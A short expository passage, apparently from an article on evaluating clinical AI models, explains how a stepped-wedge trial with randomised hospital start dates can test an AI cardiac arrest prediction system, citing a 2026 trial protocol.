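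This reasoning depends on an existing trial, and many models have none. A group of hospitals that plans to introduce a model at every site can create one by randomising the order in which the sites start. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), published in October, is a protocol for such a "stepped-wedge" trial. Each hospital begins with usual care and switches to the alerts on a randomly chosen date, so in any month the researchers can compare hospitals that have switched with those that have not. Every hospital eventually gets the alerts, but the comparison is possible only if the group plans it before the first hospital switches them on.
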